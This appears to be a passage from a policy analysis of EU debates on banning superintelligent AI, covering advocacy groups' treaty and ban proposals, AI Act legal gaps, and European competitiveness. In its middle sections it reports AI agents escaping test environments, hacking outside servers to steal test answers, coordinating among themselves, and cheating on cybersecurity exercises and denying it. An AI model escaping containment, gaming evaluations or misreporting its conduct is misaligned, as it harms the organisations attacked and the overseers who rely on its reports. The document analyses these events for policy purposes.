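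On 12 November, Parliament adopted a resolution by 405 votes to 133, with 60 abstentions. Most of it deals with AI in democracy and public administration, but MEPs also asked for an international agreement, modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, on technologies with global security implications (The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*, 2026). The resolution doesn't bind the Commission or the member states. Non-proliferation is an imperfect model for a ban, since the 1968 treaty let five states keep their weapons.

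### What each group asks for

PauseAI's German branch has the most explicit demand for a treaty. In January 2026 it entered its position in the Bundestag's lobby register as *Internationales Abkommen für eine sichere und kontrollierbare Entwicklung fortgeschrittener KI-Systeme* ("International agreement for a safe and controllable development of advanced AI systems"). The group wants international law to ban the development of superintelligence until the Statement's two conditions are met. An international authority would approve training runs above certain technical thresholds, and independent testers would check systems before deployment. The group wants Germany to press for this in the EU and the UN.

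PauseAI Germany compares its proposed authority to the IAEA, as Voss did with his inspection regime. But the IAEA inspects nuclear material and sets safety standards, while national regulators license the reactors. An authority that could refuse a training run would be considerably more powerful than the IAEA. The entry gives no figure for the thresholds.

ControlAI's strategy starts in national parliaments, where it aims to convince lawmakers of the extinction risk and then help them pass national bans on superintelligence (ControlAI, 2026). It then relies on a coalition of countries to negotiate and enforce an international ban. About half of the British lawmakers it briefs later support its campaign. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords, leads the British effort, according to Fortune (2026).

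The German campaign is much less advanced. ControlAI had one employee in Germany in early 2026. Its *Campaign Statement* for the country lists one supporter, Matthias David Mieves, and includes the sentence "Canada should negotiate", evidently left over from the Canadian version. ControlAI plans to establish a presence in every G7 country, which would add France and Italy, but its published plans don't mention the EU institutions.

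Its most concrete product is a British bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026. He argued that "no company, government or individual" can keep superintelligent AI under human control (Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*). ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* presents the domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement.

The published draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence differently from FLI. It covers AI that can seriously damage British security because it is able to neutralise, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police. Whether an AI is illegal would depend on this ability, however well or badly it performs at other tasks.

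The draft also targets "precursors", since a court can't wait for such a system to appear. These include skill at cyberattack, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Suppose a British company trains a new programming model that is clearly better than before at breaking into networks on its own. The draft then presumes that there was a substantial risk of contributing to superintelligence. To convict the company of recklessness, a prosecutor would still have to show that it ignored the risk, or went ahead where a reasonable developer would have stopped. The draft also bans outright any AI research in which AI systems do a substantial part of the work without human approval at each stage.

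Under the draft, intending to produce benefits, following a voluntary code or doing the work alongside other research would not be a defence. Individuals could face life imprisonment, and companies a fine of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Courts would have the model destroyed. Unlike the Statement, the draft sets no conditions for lifting the ban, so only a new law could lift it.

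The bill is unlikely to pass, because private members' bills rarely do without government support. More than 70 MPs and peers asked Andy Burnham's government to support it, but the government replied that the bill was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). In the US, Senator Bernie Sanders was preparing a similar bill (Perrigo, 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*).

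CeSIA wants red lines, meaning specific AI uses or behaviours that would be banned everywhere, whatever their benefits. It led the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* with The Future Society and a research centre at Berkeley, and launched it at the UN in September 2025. The *Global Call* urges governments to reach an enforceable international agreement by the end of 2026. Benifei, Lagodinsky and the former Italian prime minister Enrico Letta signed it (Armangau, *European lawmakers join Nobel laureates and tech leaders*). Governments will almost certainly miss the deadline, since Parliament was still asking for an international agreement in mid-November.

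Red lines prohibit particular conduct rather than a level of capability, as a ban on superintelligence would. Some restrict people, for example by forbidding mass surveillance with AI. Others restrict the AI itself, for example by requiring it to refuse to help with a biological weapon no matter who asks. Red lines may not be more moderate than a ban on superintelligence. The OECD.AI essay puts the burden of proof on developers but concedes that they "probably" can't prove compliance for many current language models. If regulators applied that standard strictly, they would have to keep many of today's models off the market, whereas the Statement would not restrict those models.

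In its model treaty of July 2026, FLI tries to connect these demands. More than 25 specialists in international governance helped to write it. CeSIA contributed the red lines, including autonomous cyberweapons, help with weapons of mass destruction and the circumvention of human control. FLI's *What does global governance of AI look like?* describes an interactive tool, the AI Treaty Builder, that lets users assemble an agreement from components, so two governments could start from FLI's material and end up with quite different treaties.

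| Group | Main demand | Who would have to adopt it |
|---|---|---|
| FLI | Ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold; model treaty | Governments, by treaty |
| PauseAI | Pause in developing superintelligence; the German branch wants a ban and an authority that approves training runs | Governments, by treaty, with Germany pressing in the EU and UN |
| ControlAI | Ban on developing superintelligence and limits on its precursors | National parliaments first, then governments by treaty |
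| CeSIA and The Future Society | Red lines for specific uses and behaviours | Governments, by international agreement |

None of the five groups appears to have proposed amending the AI Act to prohibit superintelligence. Their demands about EU law concern existing rules.

### What an EU ban would require

Article 5 of the AI Act already prohibits certain practices, including social scoring and some forms of manipulation. Companies may not put such systems on the market or into service, and no one may use them. Adding superintelligence to the list would be the simplest amendment, but it would not address the concern behind the Statement. Advocates of a ban fear a system that escapes control, which could happen in the developer's own data centre before anyone sold it.

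A ban on development would also require changing Article 2's exemption for work done before a model reaches the market. Lawyers dispute whether this exemption covers the 2026 incidents in which AI agents escaped from test environments. Article 2 also excludes models built solely for scientific research and systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A ban that left those exclusions in place would allow a government to build superintelligence for its army.

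To ban superintelligence, the EU would need a definition that officials can apply before such a system exists. It could use a computing threshold, as the AI Act does, but the Act's threshold triggers duties for models that companies already sell, so a ban would need a much higher figure or a different measure. The EU could instead use ControlAI's list of precursor skills, but this would restrict systems well short of superintelligence.

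The procedure is less of an obstacle. Article 112 requires the Commission to review the list of prohibited practices regularly, which gives advocates regular opportunities to ask for an addition. To change the list, the Commission would still have to propose a law, and Parliament and the Council would have to adopt it.

In principle, lawmakers could also ban superintelligence faster by adding the ban to a later omnibus, as they did for nudifier systems. None of the five groups appears to have used this precedent. The precedent would help them more with procedure than with substance, since the nudifier ban addressed a harm that already had victims.

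The EU may also lack the power to ban the development of superintelligence. The AI Act rests mainly on Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows common rules for the internal market. That purpose supports a ban on selling a product more easily than a ban on developing something that nobody may sell. In 2000, the EU's Court of Justice annulled a directive on tobacco advertising because it went beyond what the internal market justified. Supporters of a ban could answer that different national bans would fragment the market for AI development, and ControlAI's country-by-country strategy could eventually strengthen that argument.

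## Where the advocates and their critics disagree

Finding a legal basis is one obstacle to limits on AI. The five groups and their critics also disagree about what Europe would lose by adopting them, how near the danger is, whether the AI Act covers the incidents of 2026, and how much the EU can do without the United States.

### The cost to Europe

On 15 October 2026, 59 European entrepreneurs and scientists published an open letter to the EU's leaders, The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026). Signatories included the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, the Nobel laureate Philippe Aghion, and the chief executives of the AI companies ElevenLabs and Lovable, according to Euronews' *Europe cannot 'sleep through the AI revolution'* (2026). They warned that Europe has far less capital and computing power than its rivals and is much worse at helping companies grow.

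Simplification is the first of the letter's five priorities. The letter calls the Omnibus "a welcome start" and asks for binding simplification across the EU's digital rules. But its examples are a single legal regime for companies in all member states and common rules for employee stock options, not changes to the systemic-risk rules. Much of the letter asks for investment, computing power, data and research institutes, with money from the EU's 2028–2034 budget, which governments are negotiating now. The EU could do nearly all of this without changing the systemic-risk rules.

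CeSIA had answered the general argument in its July newsletter comparing AI with aviation. It wrote that the AI Act "imposes nothing on users" and binds only a handful of leading providers. That is true of the systemic-risk rules but not of the whole Act. Organisations that use high-risk systems also have duties, and from December 2027 some of them must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before using it.

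The rules apply to few providers but could still be expensive for each one. Suppose compliance takes 100 specialists who cost €200,000 a year each, or €20 million in total. That is 2% of a €1 billion development budget but 20% of a €100 million one. American companies have the biggest budgets, so a European challenger such as Mistral could have to spend a larger share of its budget on compliance than the companies it is trying to catch. There are few public figures on the real cost. In 2021 the Commission estimated €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, but that is little help in estimating the cost for the most capable models.

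CeSIA's reply on timing is better. It argues that the Act can't have caused Europe's lag, because the Act did not exist when ChatGPT launched and the Commission could not impose penalties until August 2026. But the Act could still widen the gap from now on. The letter's signatories also complain about the whole digital rulebook, parts of which are much older than ChatGPT.

The best-known delays came from those other laws. Meta postponed its AI assistant in the EU in 2024 after the Irish data-protection authority objected to its plan to train on users' posts. Apple held back AI features the same year and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. Both companies released the delayed products in 2025, before the systemic-risk rules applied.

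On 12 June 2026, after a US export-control decision, Anthropic switched off its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and European users lost access. In August, Willemijn Aerdts, the Dutch state secretary responsible for the digital economy, told parliament in reply to its questions that Europe had no comparable model (Aerdts (2026), in *Beantwoording Kamervragen over het wereldwijd uitschakelen van Anthropic's Fable- en Mythos-modellen*). But she rated the direct effect of losing a single model on competitiveness as low, because enough good alternatives remained. By the same reasoning, a short delay to one model under EU rules would do little harm to competitiveness. The systemic-risk rules apply to all the leading models, however, and a delay to all of them at once would be more serious.

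Aerdts lists computing power, capital, talent and good data as the conditions for a leading European model. In its questions, Parliament cited 2025 estimates that Europe had about 5% of the world's AI computing power and the US about 80%, and the government had no newer figures. Lighter reporting duties would do very little to close this 16-to-one gap.

CeSIA also replies that aviation grew because of safety standards. Certification probably helped persuade people to fly, but CeSIA gives no evidence of how much. Aviation is also an awkward model for Europeans who want new competitors, because Airbus and Boeing make most of the world's large airliners, and the cost of developing and certifying a new airliner helps keep other companies out. Airbus also signed the 2025 letter asking the EU to pause the AI rules.

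The evidence so far suggests that money and computing power affect Europe's position far more than the systemic-risk rules do. A fairer test began in August 2026, when the AI Office gained its powers. If providers start releasing models noticeably later in the EU than in the US and can show that these rules are the reason, the critics will have a much better case.

Some experts want both safety and growth. Aghion signed the October letter and sits on the expert council behind Schnitzer, Privitera and colleagues' *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), which warns about loss of control over AI and the concentration of AI wealth outside Europe.

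### How near the danger is

In May 2025 von der Leyen said that AI was expected to approach human reasoning "next year". RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reports that more than 70 AI scientists wrote to her that November asking her to retract the statement. They accused her of promoting "AI hype" from tech companies and asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence. One of them, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, warned that the Commission risked proposing harmful policies and wasting public funds during a "dangerous bubble".

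The Commission retreated from what von der Leyen had said, replying that it was not predicting human-level AI within a year, only saying that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested. But the letter is a poor argument for weaker rules. Shrishak also worried about the Commission "being complicit in AI harms", and someone who thinks superintelligence is far away can still want companies to test the models they sell today. Doubts about timing mainly weaken the case that a ban is urgent.

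Critics also point to the companies' motives. Georgi Gotev argues in EUalive's *Will superintelligence kill us?* (2026) that leading developers warn of risks to humanity while wanting Washington to curb the downloadable models that undercut their prices. He concludes that both claims can be partly true. A commercial motive is a good reason to check a company's warning against events, including those of the summer of 2026.

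In July, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, including its flagship Sol, had left their test environment during an internal evaluation. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, to steal the answers to the test. Stan calls it the first documented case of an AI agent escaping a test and attacking another company's live systems. Anthropic then reported that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

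*Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI* (Fortunato, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident coordinated by exchanging tens of thousands of messages through shared infrastructure. Fortunato thinks each step towards this messaging system was rational for the individual agent, so nobody had to plan the result.

These incidents are stronger evidence than the staged tests that Russell cited in the European Parliament, because the agents got into real systems without the owners' consent. They also fit a pattern, since the UK's AI Security Institute reported that every leading model it tested had tried to cheat in cybersecurity exercises and that some did not admit it when asked.

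But the OpenAI agents were taking part in cybersecurity evaluations that involved hacking, and they attacked the wrong target. They were trying to get test answers, which is far less serious than the permanent loss of control that Russell and Fournes fear. A sceptic can reasonably describe both incidents as security failures and ask for better test environments. The advocates can answer that two of the best-funded AI companies failed to contain their 2026 models and intend to build far more capable ones. The incidents are strong evidence for outside checks on developers but less direct evidence for a ban, since they don't show how soon superintelligence will arrive or whether anyone could control it.

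The Brussels think tank CEPS called the debate "divisive" in September 2026. Its *Europe needs a more strategic approach for tackling AI risks* (2026) lists the worried side's fears, including AI-made weapons, cyberattacks, systems that pursue their own goals and systems that improve themselves without limit. AI agents have now carried out cyberattacks, but runaway self-improvement is still a prediction.

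Regular public counts of escapes and near misses would do more to settle this disagreement than new forecasts. If escapes become rarer as models improve, the sceptics will have good evidence that ordinary engineering can handle the problem. If escapes become more frequent, or agents begin to resist being stopped, waiting will be much harder to defend.

### Whether the AI Act covers escaped agents

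The AI Office took up the summer's incidents soon after it gained its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged these insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, as Constantin (2026) reports from Euronews in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. Virkkunen said in October that the Office's first requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

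In November, according to Uuk, the Commission asked for more detail on how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was "currently assessing" the companies' replies (Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). As of 6 December, the Commission had not announced an investigation.

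The two companies have a serious legal defence, because both incidents happened during tests and some lawyers think the Act's exemption for pre-release work covers them. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The exemption has limits that might help the Commission:

- It ends once a model is on the market. If OpenAI was already selling Sol when the test took place, the exemption should not cover Sol, though it could still cover the other model.
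- It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. But the Act defines such testing as something a company does on purpose to gather data, so an accidental escape fits the definition badly.
- Article 55 requires providers to assess systemic risks that arise from development. A company that later sells the model may have to show that it took an escape into account.

The last of these looks like the most promising basis for a case, because the Commission would not have to show that the test itself was illegal. It could ask whether the company assessed the risks well enough and reported the incident properly.

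A fine would raise further problems. OpenAI disclosed its incident in July, when the duties already applied but the Commission could not yet fine model providers. A fine for conduct before 2 August, when the Commission gained that power, could fail in court, and one for later conduct would be easier to defend. The Act's definition of systemic risk also requires a significant impact on the EU market. The Future Society and CeSIA wrote in November that AI systems had attacked European IT systems, but the Commission was still asking the companies where the EU was affected. Hugging Face has French founders and a Paris office but is an American company.

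The AI Office must manage all this with a small staff. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when the new powers took effect, about a third of the 100 that academics and campaigners had requested for the Commission's AI safety unit a year earlier. Two investigations would leave them less time to evaluate new models. The Commission's own scientific and ethics advisers have since urged Europe to expand its capacity to evaluate AI independently of the companies that build it. The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, published on 16 November, also advises against compromising existing laws. It recommends stronger testing for highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse uses, but would let lower-risk applications develop faster. This advice is close to the groups' first demand and well short of a prohibition.

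Fortunato sees a gap in the Act that more staff would not fix. The Act evaluates individual models, much as regulators before the 2008 financial crisis examined individual banks and overlooked the system they formed. A provider could study how thousands of copies of its own model behave together, and the OpenAI incident gives it good reason to. But if agents from several companies cause harm through thousands of small interactions, it could be very difficult to tell which provider is responsible.

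A formal decision, and probably a judgment from the EU's courts, would settle what the exemption covers. If the companies won, Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to close the gap. That would be awkward for the advocates, many of whom have spent two years arguing against reopening the Act.

### Whether the EU can act without Washington

Most of the leading developers are American, and the Trump administration opposes international rules. Michael Kratsios, a White House technology adviser, said in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Maxime Fournes of PauseAI told MEPs that month that the EU should go ahead anyway. He cited the EU's data-protection law (GDPR) and the Paris climate agreement as precedents, and Europe's place in chip-making as a source of leverage.

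The GDPR is a good precedent for the systemic-risk rules. American companies follow it because they want European customers, and they have the same reason to follow the AI Act. But a company could develop superintelligence in the US without selling anything in Europe, so the GDPR is a poor precedent for banning superintelligence.

The Paris Agreement supports Fournes's argument less than he suggests. He said that countries built it "despite years of American resistance", but the Obama administration helped to negotiate it in 2015. The agreement did survive later American withdrawals, but each country sets its own climate target and faces no penalty under the agreement for missing it. Other countries' efforts still help when one country makes slow progress on climate, but a single country that built an uncontrollable superintelligence could defeat the purpose of a ban.

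Fournes's strongest argument is about chips. Manufacturers of the most advanced ones depend on machines from ASML in the Netherlands, which contain optics from Carl Zeiss in Germany. No other company makes comparable machines. "This is not leverage we need to create – it already exists," he said, according to PauseAI. In principle, Europe could refuse to supply the machines unless chip-makers or their governments accepted limits on AI.

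This leverage would be hard to use. Factories in Taiwan and elsewhere already own many of ASML's machines, so an embargo would slow the growth of computing power but wouldn't shut down existing capacity. The Dutch government, not the Commission, licenses ASML's exports. ASML also makes part of its light source in California, which gives the US government leverage over the company too.

So far, most of the pressure has come from Washington. In November the Dutch government said it was unacceptable between partners for the US MATCH Act to reach ASML's sales to China (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The EU also resisted American attempts to set its chip trade policy, according to Euronews' *EU pushes back against US bid to dictate China trade policy* (2026). But the Netherlands also joined Pax Silica, a US-backed alliance on AI and chips, in the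 summer of 2026. A government that wants to defend its exports and cooperate with Washington is unlikely to start an embargo at PauseAI's request.

Boekestijn (2026), in *Europa moet trachten wederkerigheid af te dwingen bij de VS* ("Europe must try to enforce reciprocity with the US"), proposes using the same leverage to gain access to the most advanced American models. Europe would withhold ASML machines until it got that access. It could hardly use the same embargo to demand an end to the models' development as well.

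Diplomacy has gone further than Fournes might have expected in February. On 22 September, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the Commission called for mandatory testing before AI companies release advanced models, involving outside experts with enough access to assess the risks. They also asked governments to share reports of serious incidents and to consider an international body that would set standards and verify compliance. Germany, home of Zeiss, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, signed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* that the US, China, the UK, France, Japan and India did not. France's absence is a problem within the EU itself, since France is home to Mistral.

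American politics may also be shifting. The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, partly over concerns about AI and data centres, and the EU renewed its push for a global agreement. This partly supports Fournes's argument that "American administrations change" and that a framework should be ready when they do. But Trump remains president and can still threaten tariffs or restrict exports, and von der Leyen said that talks with Congress would take time.

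The Commission has endorsed a stricter rule abroad than the EU applies at home. The AI Act does not require outside experts to test every advanced model before release, but the Commission could propose that requirement for the European market without American consent. If developers kept selling in Europe and used the same tests worldwide, Fournes would have evidence for his comparison with the GDPR. Developers might instead release their best models late in Europe or not at all. Washington can also cut off access, as events in June showed.
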